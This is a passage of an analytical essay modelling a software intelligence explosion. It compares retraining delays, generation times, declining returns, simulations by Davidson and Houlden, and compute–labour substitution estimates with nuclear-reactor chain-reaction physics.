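In a research note, Davidson estimates how much of the gain in software efficiency goes into shortening training. He treats development as two steps in sequence, improving the software and retraining the AI, so the whole cycle runs twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. He estimates very roughly that software must double five times before the research step runs twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. If λ is 1, five doublings correspond to an r of 1.25. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling of efficiency. Progress still accelerates,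 but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer.

By the same reasoning, retraining always adds one to the number of software doublings needed to double the pace. A finite number stays finite, so in this analysis retraining cannot turn an accelerating loop into a fizzle. The extra doubling matters most in the most extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

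The analysis assumes that halving the computation halves the time it takes, which requires the work to divide well among many chips. Davidson says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if the work doesn't divide well. On the other hand, he treats the steps as strictly sequential, although developers can keep improving algorithms while a model trains.

He also built a simple spreadsheet model in which AI has just taken over all research and algorithmic efficiency initially doubles about every month. One version applies every improvement immediately, while the other retrains the AI continuously. The table gives the months until software reaches infinity in the model. The values of r are derived from his numbers, assuming λ is 1.

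| Software doublings needed to double the pace | r | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delay here is far more than 20% because training runs are still long when the explosion starts. After 60 days, each new unit of training computation is worth four of the old ones, but the AI's total training has risen by only 60%, because 100 days of less efficient training still make up most of it. In the earlier analysis, automation is gradual and developers shorten their training runs along the way, so Davidson expects retraining to matter more if automation is sudden. He thinks an explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months if the first run took 100 days, unless gains that need no retraining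 were large.

Part of the slowdown may come from how he set up the comparison. The version with retraining uses half the computing power for training and half for research, while the other uses all of it for research. Halving the research effort could double the time even if training took no time.

Retraining slows self-improving AI much less than delayed neutrons slow a reactor. By Yudkowsky's figures, removing the delay from the Chicago pile while keeping k the same would make it grow 1,200 times faster. Removing retraining from Davidson's model makes the intelligence explosion only two to three and a half times faster. If so, Pesce's argument that delays keep self-improving AI governable, as they do a reactor, is weaker. The delays in AI are also less dependable, because AI research can shorten training runs, while no reactor operator can change how long fission products take to decay.

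### What it takes to reach infinity

Eth and Davidson write that if each training run is somewhat faster than the last, the duration of runs could eventually approach zero. Ord works out how runs would have to shorten for growth to become singular. He borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

Ord objects to the way the usual equations treat feedback. In the standard equation, the smallest improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one, so any r above 1 gives singular growth. Real improvements arrive in separate steps. He therefore counts rounds: the nth round takes a time Tₙ and raises the level of AI by an amount ΔAₙ. His theorem states that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

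- The round times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the round times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many rounds leave AI below some ceiling. If the round times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and the gains pass every finite level before then.

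Growth can be singular only if all the training runs together take a finite time, which requires more than each run being shorter than the last. If the first run takes 60 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, the runs last 60, 30, 15, 7.5 days and so on, and the endless series finishes within 120 days. If the nth run instead takes 60/n days, the runs last 60, 30, 20, 15 days and so on. Their lengths also approach zero, and the thousandth takes under an hour and a half. But the first thousand take about 450 days in total, the first million take about 860, and the total keeps rising without limit, so growth cannot be singular however much each run adds. The total also has no limit if each run is shorter than the last but none takes less than a week.

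The size of the gains has surprisingly little effect on whether a singularity occurs. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2 raised to the power A, so A grows far faster than exponentially, but the round times shrink as 1/n and there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but the round times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

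Ord retells an older thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows how round times might shrink fast enough. Chips had been doubling in speed at a steady rate. If AI researchers running on those chips took over the work of improving them, each doubling of chip speed would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the series would end after four years. Ord considers this instructive but impractical, partly because better chips need more and more research and because there is a limit to how quickly factories can produce a new generation.

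He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can't be singular, meaning it can't reach infinity at a finite date, but it can still be super-exponential. Growth settles into an exponential if each round adds the same percentage, as in a pile with a constant k, and stays faster than any exponential if the percentage keeps rising.

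The papers example can show how much difference a minimum makes, though this calculation is not Ord's. The explosion case has r at 1.71 and starts with one AI researcher. If every paper improves the software as soon as it is written, and the workforce grows continuously, the equation reaches infinity after 5.6 months. The earlier version took eight months because its workforce grew only at each full doubling. The next version assumes that papers take effect only at the end of each month.

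| Months elapsed | Papers take effect at once | Papers take effect monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 researchers | 2.3 researchers |
| 4 | 20 | 7 |
| 6 | past infinity | 40 |
| 8 | past infinity | about 980 |
| 10 | past infinity | 1.8 million |
| 12 | past infinity | 3 million billion |

The monthly version never reaches infinity, but by the twelfth month the software doubles about 19 times within a single round. Ord stresses the difference between generation time and doubling time because the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. A minimum round time of a month would postpone an explosion by a few months, but other limits would have to stop it.

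The distinction also affects what people can infer from data. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard equation, a growth rate that rises with the level of software points to a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after one year and 81 million times after two, and still finite at every later date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the equation, because the outcome depends on all future round times and gains. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

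Davidson's spreadsheet model reaches infinity in finite time even with retraining, because retraining has no minimum duration. It is continuous, so the AI improves a little at every moment. If each new AI instead needed a complete training run of at least a week, progress in the spreadsheet model could accelerate for as long as its equations held, but it would not reach infinity at any finite date.

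Ord's result is also less sensitive to the choice of scale than the r threshold is, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without much change in the AI. If an AI stopped making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, while its success rate would only reach 100%. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system might still lack abilities that the test does not cover.

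If generation times have a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the rate human researchers sustain. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generations can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, until software approaches its own limits. This assumes that each generation adds a constant percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible but does not try to show. On this account, super-exponential growth is a transition between two exponential rates, and the gap between them depends on how short a generation can become.

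### How sharp the threshold is

Yudkowsky's early blog post contrasted piles just below and just above k = 1. Over 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001 and shrinks by about the same factor if k is 0.999. Those generations would take less than a second at the prompt generation time worked out above, and about 17 minutes even at a tenth of a second each.

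The large difference comes from the number of generations. After only 100 generations, one pile would be 10.5% above its starting level and the other 9.5% below, and an observer with an imprecise counter might not be able to tell which was which.

If each doubling counts as a generation, software research has far fewer generations than a neutron chain reaction. The next table applies the earlier rule for λ = 1, that each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). It also shows how long ten doublings take if the first takes one month.

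| r | Growth rate after 10 doublings | Growth rate after 50 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.18 | × 0.00017 | 24.6 months |
| 0.99 | × 0.93 | × 0.70 | 10.3 months |
| 0.999 | × 0.993 | × 0.966 | 10.0 months |
| 1.001 | × 1.007 | × 1.035 | 10.0 months |
| 1.01 | × 1.07 | × 1.41 | 9.7 months |
| 1.2 | × 3.2 | × 320 | 6.3 months |

If r is 1.001, fifty doublings make software about a million billion times better but raise its growth rate by only 3.5%. Software would have to double more than 14,000 times for its growth rate to rise 22,000-fold, as the number of neutrons did in the pile, and it would reach limits on how far it can improve long before then. If r is 1.2, the growth rate rises about 320-fold over fifty doublings but only about triples over ten. A clear margin above 1 therefore still makes a very large difference if software has room for fifty doublings.

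Ord warns that all of these feedback loops are extremely sensitive near their borderlines, and that measurements of AI are rough and noisy, so it may be very hard to tell from data which side a loop is on. This sensitivity affects where growth eventually leads much more than it affects the first thousandfold improvement. Two developers with r at 0.99 and 1.01 would complete that improvement within three weeks of each other, although under the equation the first would keep slowing down forever and the second would head for infinity. For the next few years of progress, how far r is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1, and the initial doubling time may matter more than either.

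## Returns that decline as progress continues

Software on fixed hardware has some limit, so r cannot stay above 1 forever. People often make this point by saying that AI research has diminishing returns, but the phrase can mean two things. One is that each improvement is harder to find than the last. The standard equation already includes this through the difficulty parameter, β. It is compatible with any constant r, so progress can keep accelerating even as research gets harder at a constant rate. The other meaning is that r itself falls as software improves, which ends the acceleration once r drops below 1.

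### Harder research with a constant r

When r is constant, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 1.5, the factor is 1.59, so the eleventh doubling takes about 100 times as much research as the first. But after ten doublings, the same hardware can do 1,024 times as much research, so if λ is 1, the eleventh doubling takes about a tenth as long as the first.

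Some of the best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

Chip research appears to have a high r, even though its growing number of researchers might suggest a field running out of ideas. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Dividing twenty by 4.2 gives an r of nearly 5. Forethought cites similar values for the cost of computing, about 7 for hardware in the long run and about 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, and says that both may be somewhat too high.

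The 18-fold figure also cannot show whether r was falling, because it covers only the period as a whole. If the first ten doublings of density had needed 1.5 doublings of researchers and the last ten had needed 2.7, the total would still be 4.2, but r would have fallen from 6.7 to 3.7.

### Why r should fall

The strongest reason to expect r to fall is that any given hardware limits how well software can perform. Forethought pointed out in an August 2025 paper that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform like a top human expert. At the limit, no amount of research would double software again, so r would be zero.

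But the limit may be far away. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think it lies just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. Training that first AI will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which leaves room for efficiency gains.

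Returns may also decline because software research comes to resemble other fields. Forethought cites Bloom and colleagues' paper, among others, for the claim that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software. If software is unusual because it is young, its r may fall towards the average as it matures. This argument is weaker than the one from physical limits, since some fields keep unusually high returns for decades, as chips did.

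The growth of hardware may also have inflated past values of r. Eth and Davidson note that researchers have had far more computing power in recent years, which let them invent algorithms that work only at previously untried scales. They may have picked the easiest ideas at each new scale. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have no new scales to explore, and r would drop in one step, whereas the approach to a limit lowers it gradually.

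To estimate this effect, Forethought compares two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed, which excludes gains that appear only at larger scales. Forethought therefore multiplies its estimate of r by 9/16, a cut of almost half. However, OpenAI's method does not quite hold hardware constant, because the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrank each year. The studies also used different methods and covered different periods, so hardware may not explain the whole gap. Eth and Davidson consider the question open and suggest checking whether particular advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, depended on growing hardware.

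If r falls with each improvement, the chance of an explosion also depends on how far r falls before AI takes over the research. Forethought assumes that r drops by about 0.17 with each tenfold improvement in software, and that three such improvements by 2030 would lower it by about 0.5. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives early, because r will have had less time to fall.

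### Fuel use in a reactor

A reactor's k falls for a similar reason. Each fission destroys a fuel nucleus, and some of the fragments absorb neutrons that might have caused another fission. Engineers therefore load more fuel than the reactor needs at first, and hold k at 1 with absorbers such as control rods. Operators withdraw the absorbers as the fuel is used up. When they have none left to withdraw, the reactor needs fresh fuel.

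In AI research, the automation share, s, could have the same role as the absorbers. The multiplication factor of a partly automated loop is r × s, so rising automation can make up for a falling r. Suppose r drops from 1.5 to 1.2 and then to 0.9. A laboratory could keep r × s at 0.9 by raising s from 0.6 to 0.75 and then to 1. Feedback would still amplify outside inputs tenfold, even though r had fallen by 40%. Someone who tracked only r × s would not notice the fall in r until all the work was automated.

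Hardware growth may have sustained software progress the way refuelling sustains a reactor. If each new scale of hardware brought a fresh supply of easy ideas, an r measured over those years would overstate how long software progress could sustain itself once hardware stopped growing.

The comparison fails when it comes to predicting the decline. Each fission uses up one nucleus and releases a known amount of energy, so engineers can calculate from a reactor's output how much fuel is gone and plan refuelling well in advance. Nobody can count the discoveries left in AI research. Forethought estimates that, when AI can first do all the research, software will have room to improve by a factor of between one million and ten million billion. With that much uncertainty about the fuel supply, an engineer could not say whether a reactor would last for a day or for millions of years.

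### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, λ is 1, and the first doubling of software takes 30 days. Let r start at 1.5 and fall by 0.1 with each doubling, reaching zero after fifteen doublings. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, where r is the value at the start of the previous doubling.

| Doubling | r at the start | Time taken | Growth rate compared with the first doubling | Total improvement |
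|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 30 days | × 1 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1.4 | 23.8 days | × 1.26 | 4 |
| 3rd | 1.3 | 19.5 days | × 1.54 | 8 |
| 4th | 1.2 | 16.6 days | × 1.80 | 16 |
| 5th | 1.1 | 14.8 days | × 2.02 | 32 |
| 6th | 1.0 | 13.9 days | × 2.15 | 64 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 13.9 days | × 2.15 | 128 |
| 8th | 0.8 | 15.0 days | × 1.99 | 256 |
| 9th | 0.7 | 17.9 days | × 1.68 | 512 |
| 10th | 0.6 | 24.1 days | × 1.25 | 1,024 |
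| 11th | 0.5 | 38.2 days | × 0.79 | 2,048 |
| 12th | 0.4 | 76.4 days | × 0.39 | 4,096 |
| 13th | 0.3 | 216 days | × 0.14 | 8,192 |
| 14th | 0.2 | 3 years | × 0.028 | 16,384 |
| 15th | 0.1 | 48 years | × 0.0017 | 32,768 |

The growth rate peaks at about 2.15 times its starting value as r reaches 1. The number of neutrons in a pile likewise peaks as k falls below 1, and then declines. But most of the improvement in software comes after its growth rate peaks. By day 133, when the seventh doubling ends, software is 128 times better than at the start, and by day 304 it has improved another 32-fold.

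The end is abrupt because each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, while the workforce only doubles. That factor is 2 at r = 1, 4 at r = 0.5 and 1,024 at r = 0.1.

If r had stayed at 1.5, the equation would have reached infinity on day 145. In the example, where r falls, software has doubled almost eight times by then. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. The third doubling ends less than a day later with a falling r than with a constant one, and the fifth ends about five days later.

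The height of the peak depends on how gradually r falls. If r fell by 0.05 per doubling, the limit would be thirty doublings away and the growth rate would peak at about 4.2 times its starting value. The timing of the decline also matters. If r stayed at 1.5 for ten doublings and then fell by 0.3 per doubling, it would still reach zero at the original limit of fifteen doublings, but the growth rate would peak at about 14 times its starting value.

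### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

In Forethought's August 2025 paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use the same rule to estimate how large an explosion might be. Their simulations begin when AI has just replaced each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Hardware then stays fixed. Each time software doubles, r falls by a constant amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit.

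They run the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last quantity, p, is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of parallel AI labour doubles. It replaces λ in the rule for doubling times because research in the model also depends on computing power for experiments. The estimate of the initial speed-up comes from surveys of researchers and simple calculations, most of which gave figures between 5 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems may have made the easiest discoveries by then.

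The table shows how often the simulations packed a given amount of progress into a short time.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The authors round these figures to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. A "year's worth" means a year of recent progress from hardware and software together. In the model, half of that progress comes from software, so six years' worth of software progress alone counts as three years' worth of combined progress.

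A simulation can pass the three-year mark with r below 1 throughout, so the 60% is not the probability of an explosion. At the median, software progress becomes eight times as fast on the first day. If that pace held steady for a year, it would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress by the paper's measure. The chance that progress accelerates at first is also roughly 60%, because about 58% of the paper's distribution for r lies above 1, but this is a separate result.

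At the medians, feedback adds little to the pace. The following figures are derived from the paper's rule but are not among its published results. If r starts at 1.2, p is 0.3, and the limit is 44 doublings away (the median of 11 years at the paper's conversion rate of four doublings a year), the pace rises by only about a sixth before r falls to 1. If the limit is twice as many doublings away, the pace rises by about a third. Near the middle of the ranges, the explosion is therefore mostly a sudden jump in speed, followed by a long period in which r changes the pace only slowly.

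Ten years' worth of progress in a year is much more demanding: the authors say it requires room for more than a ten-billion-fold improvement and returns that stay favourable until software is close to the limit. They consider this combination plausible but unlikely. Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is between three and four doublings.

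#### How far away the limit is

Much of this disagreement is about the distance to the limit, which Davidson and Houlden estimate in two stages. They first compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ computing operations over thirty years of learning, and they assume that the first AI to automate all AI research will need about 10²⁸ for its training. Matching human efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

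They then ask how much more efficient than a human learner an AI could become:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the differences that make some people more able | 3 to 10 times |
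| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between about ten thousand and a hundred trillion. The paper lowers the upper figure to ten billion because it seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Including the stage up to human efficiency gives the full range, from a millionfold to ten million billion.

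Because the factors are multiplied together, the total is very sensitive to guesses about each one. The first row alone spans a factor of 10,000, and it assumes that a rule for how much data language models need also applies to brains, which may learn differently. The paper acknowledges that the gains would be far larger than any on record. The training efficiency of systems like GPT-2, an early language model, rose about a hundredfold in three years, and Epoch found no gain much larger than that over any period.

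#### Caveats about the model

Davidson and Houlden describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They say the steady fall in r is a very specific assumption and could be too fast or too slow. The model also does not represent how AI would improve software, for example by writing better training data or designing new algorithms. It assumes that each doubling of effective computing power will improve AI as much as it has in the past, which could be too optimistic if developers need a lot of computing power to generate good data.

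The simulation may also overestimate progress, because less capable AI could speed up research well before full automation. This would use up some of the easy improvements, so r would be lower and the limit closer when the simulation starts. The authors test a version in which the speed-up builds gradually, and report that their broad conclusion holds. Their assumption of fixed hardware instead underestimates progress, because researchers would probably keep getting new chips.

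They also test the effect of retraining, which changes the results by no more than two percentage points. When r is falling, retraining slows the acceleration, but developers can let training runs lengthen again as progress slows, which softens the decline.

### What a limited range of data can show

The simulations need a starting value of r and an assumption about how r changes as progress continues. Data can at best supply the starting value. Ord warns that limited data cannot confirm or rule out singular growth, and this warning also applies to measured returns.

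His argument starts from a more general equation, in which the speed of improvement is some function f(A) of the level of software. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to get from the present level, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive, growth is singular exactly when this total time is finite. Measurements cover only a finite range of A, which adds only a finite amount of time, so whether growth is singular depends on f(A) beyond that range.

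Measuring r at one point cannot settle whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date, as one of Ord's examples shows. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The speed of improvement is then proportional to A × log(A). A 1% rise in A always raises the speed by more than 1%, so in the terms used here r is always above 1. Yet growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, because r keeps falling towards 1 without reaching it.

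By contrast, a speed proportional to A^1.1 does lead to infinity at a finite date. At 22,000 AI researchers, a 1% rise in A increases the speed by 1.1% in both cases, so even a perfect measurement at that point could not tell them apart. After another thousandfold increase in A, the figure is still 1.1% for the power law but has fallen to 1.06% for the logarithmic case, so distinguishing them requires detecting this small decline.

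Ord still counts such measurements as evidence. Returns above the threshold over some range make singular growth more likely, and returns below it make it less likely. He also suggests looking at how the returns have been changing, and at how far and how quickly generation times can shrink.

Someone who knew the trend in r could also forecast when acceleration might end. In the worked example, someone who measured values of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 could extend the line and predict that r would reach 1 after three more steps, much as Fermi's team extended their curve to predict the critical layer. Someone who knew only the average, 1.4, would predict endless acceleration.

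The trend, however, is much harder to measure than the level. An error of 5 to 7% in comparing two successive doubling times changes the inferred r by about 0.2 at the start of the example. If each estimate has an independent error that is typically about 0.2, three of them give a slope of −0.1 with a standard error of 0.14, so r could also be constant or rising. Six estimates reduce the standard error to about 0.05, but they take seven doublings to get, and by then it is day 133 and the growth rate has already peaked. Fermi could pause between layers for as long as he needed to get a better count, whereas an accelerating research programme leaves less time for each successive measurement unless somebody stops it.

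### Returns that rise for a time

A falling trend need not continue either. In some reactors, engineers mix the fuel with an absorber that neutrons gradually destroy. If the absorber disappears faster than the fuel, k would rise for a while before falling, provided the operators left the control rods alone. Burtsev describes a similar scenario for software, in which more of each gain survives as AI improves.

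A period of low returns delays an explosion but does not rule one out. Suppose r is 0.8 for ten doublings and 1.5 afterwards, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of 30 days. The first ten doublings take about two years, and each is slower than the last. Progress then accelerates, and the equation's solution reaches infinity a little over two years later. Anyone who measured r during the first two years would have found it below 1 and expected a fizzle.

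A new paradigm, a different basic approach to building AI, could produce such a change. Eth and Davidson suggest that if experiments became the bottleneck, a large AI workforce might move from machine learning, with its expensive training, to designing systems explicitly. New architectures might also turn extra computing power into ability more efficiently, which would raise r because each efficiency gain would then be worth more.

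In the worked example, suppose a new paradigm appears after eight doublings, when r has fallen to 0.7, and restores r to 1.5. The growth rate is then still about 1.7 times its original value, and the next wave multiplies it by another 2.15, to a peak of about 3.6 times the original. If the new paradigm appears after ten doublings instead, growth has already fallen below its original rate, and the second peak is about 1.7 times that rate, lower than the first peak.

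Researchers have little basis for predicting the returns in a paradigm that does not exist yet, so Eth and Davidson use algorithms in general as a rough guide. For problems with large datasets, close to half of the algorithm families in the analysis they cite barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. A new paradigm could therefore have a much lower r than the old one, although researchers would have little reason to adopt it unless it worked better.

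New paradigms cannot keep restoring r forever on the same hardware. Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings, including the limits of the training data, of neural networks as a method, of silicon chips and of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best system that the same amount of computation could support. A new paradigm could take AI past the neural network ceiling and raise r, but r would still have to fall to zero at the ceiling set by the hardware.

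Davidson and Houlden leave paradigm shifts out of their model. They also leave out the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research, so they expect the model to understate the chances of both very large and very small explosions. They think thirty years' worth of progress in one year would require either room for a 10³⁰-fold improvement or a major paradigm shift, and that the paradigm shift is more likely.

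## Bottlenecks and the several factors behind each number

A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop an explosion long before software reached its limits. Whether it would depends on how the quantities behind r combine. The multiplication factor k is a product of several quantities, so a surplus in one can make up for a shortage in another. In AI research, however, even a vast number of AI researchers might not make up for a shortage of chips to test their ideas on.

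### The six factors of k

Reactor engineers split k into six factors, which follow the neutrons through one generation:

k = ε × L_f × p × L_t × f × η

The table gives two sets of values from the Department of Energy textbook. The life-cycle example is the reactor in which 1,000 neutrons lead to exactly 1,000 more.

| Factor | Meaning | Life-cycle example | Practice problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε, fast fission factor | Increase in neutrons because a few cause fission while still fast | 1.04 | 1.031 |
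| L_f, fast non-leakage probability | Share of fast neutrons that stay in the core | 0.865 | 0.889 |
| p, resonance escape probability | Share that slow down without being captured | 0.80 | 0.803 |
| L_t, thermal non-leakage probability | Share of slowed neutrons that stay in the core | 0.861 | 0.905 |
| f, thermal utilization factor | Share of absorbed slow neutrons that the fuel absorbs | 0.799 | 0.751 |
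| η, reproduction factor | New neutrons for each slow neutron that the fuel absorbs | 2.02 | 2.012 |
| k | Product of all six | 1.00 | 1.006 |

Each factor is the number of neutrons at one stage divided by the number at the stage before. In the life-cycle example, 900 neutrons start to slow down and 720 finish, so p is 720/900, or 0.80. Each fission of uranium-235 releases 2.42 neutrons on average, but the reproduction factor is only about 2 because some of the neutrons that the fuel absorbs do not cause fission.

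In the practice problem, one factor makes up for another. The fuel absorbs a 6% smaller share of the slow neutrons than in the life-cycle example, but 8% more of the neutrons stay in the core, and k is slightly higher. Both sets of values are for teaching. The same textbook gives the normal range of p as 0.95 to 0.99, well above the value in either example.

A single physical change can also affect several factors. When the water in a reactor warms up, it expands, and some of it leaves the core. The remaining water absorbs fewer neutrons, which raises f. But neutrons also travel further before they slow down, so more of them leak out or are captured by uranium-238.

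One factor can compensate for another only to a limited extent, because no share can exceed 1. Stopping all leakage in the life-cycle example would raise k to 1.34. If poorer fuel then lowered the reproduction factor from 2.02 to 1.5, k would be just under 1 even without leakage, so no reactor made of that material could sustain a chain reaction, however large.

### When labour can replace computing power

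In the simplest model that includes experiments, r is also a product of λ, the weight on research labour, and 1/β. In the earlier example, where β was 0.5, r was 0.6. Halving β to 0.25 would raise r to 1.2. A low β can thus make up for a low labour weight, much as low leakage makes up for poor use of neutrons.

But this model assumes that the labour weight stays the same however much AI labour there is. Economists relax that assumption with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing power. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will then use four times as much computing power per researcher if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it will not change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing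 power. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu put this into the standard equation by replacing the research input R with a combination of computing power for experiments, K, and research labour, L:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. At σ = 1, where this formula would divide by zero, it becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

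The next table is a calculation from this formula, not a result from their paper. It keeps K at 1, gives the two inputs equal weight and sets λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, so λ/β is 2.4. Each cell shows the research input and, in brackets, the multiplication factor of the feedback loop, r × s, where s is the automation share.

| AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1.2) | 1 (1.2) | 1 (1.2) |
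| 10 | 1.8 (0.22) | 3.2 (1.2) | 4.3 (1.8) |
| 100 | 1.98 (0.02) | 10 (1.2) | 30 (2.2) |
| 1,000 | 1.998 (0.002) | 32 (1.2) | 266 (2.3) |

All three cases start above the threshold with the same loop strength. When σ is 0.5, the research input can never reach 2, and the loop drops below the threshold once AI labour has grown by 40%. When σ is 2, the loop gets stronger as AI labour grows, because labour increasingly replaces what experiments contributed. A research bottleneck weakens the loop more as the number of AI researchers rises, whereas leakage from a reactor lowers k by the same proportion however many neutrons there are.

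Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions for explosive growth, assuming that the amount of hardware is fixed and that an AI can replace any human researcher. Their φ equals 1 − β, so each condition can also be written as a limit on β.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Equivalent limit on β |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | β < 0 |
| σ exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | β < (1−γ)λ |
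| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | β < λ |

When σ is below 1, the research input has a ceiling, so β has to be negative for growth to keep accelerating, as it does with a constant human team. When σ is above 1, the weight γ drops out of the condition because AI labour eventually does almost all the research.

These conditions describe long-run growth, so the jump at σ = 1 exaggerates the difference between values close to 1. In the example above, the ceiling on research input is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Acceleration ends long before research input reaches the ceiling, when AI labour has grown 1.4-fold at σ = 0.5 and about 21-fold at σ = 0.9. A mild bottleneck could therefore allow several doublings of accelerating progress.

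### What laboratories' choices reveal about σ

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year. If a developer minimises its costs, the formula implies a simple relationship between the computing power it uses per employee and the ratio of wages to computing prices:

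ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

The slope of the line through the data is then an estimate of σ. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and developers used so much more of it per employee that the estimate is 2.58. With an elasticity this high, AI labour could readily replace computing power.

Whitfill and Wu then assume instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment uses more computing power, so a near-frontier experiment can become more expensive even while each calculation gets cheaper. They therefore replace K with the number of such experiments a developer can run, which depends on its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate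 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

| Sample or method | Estimate of σ with raw computing power | Estimate of σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
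| Local wages used to correct for other causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper calls the results qualitatively similar across all these checks. That is true of the frontier column, where every estimate is close to zero or below it. But in the other column, calculating prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. The lower estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true value could also be exactly 1.

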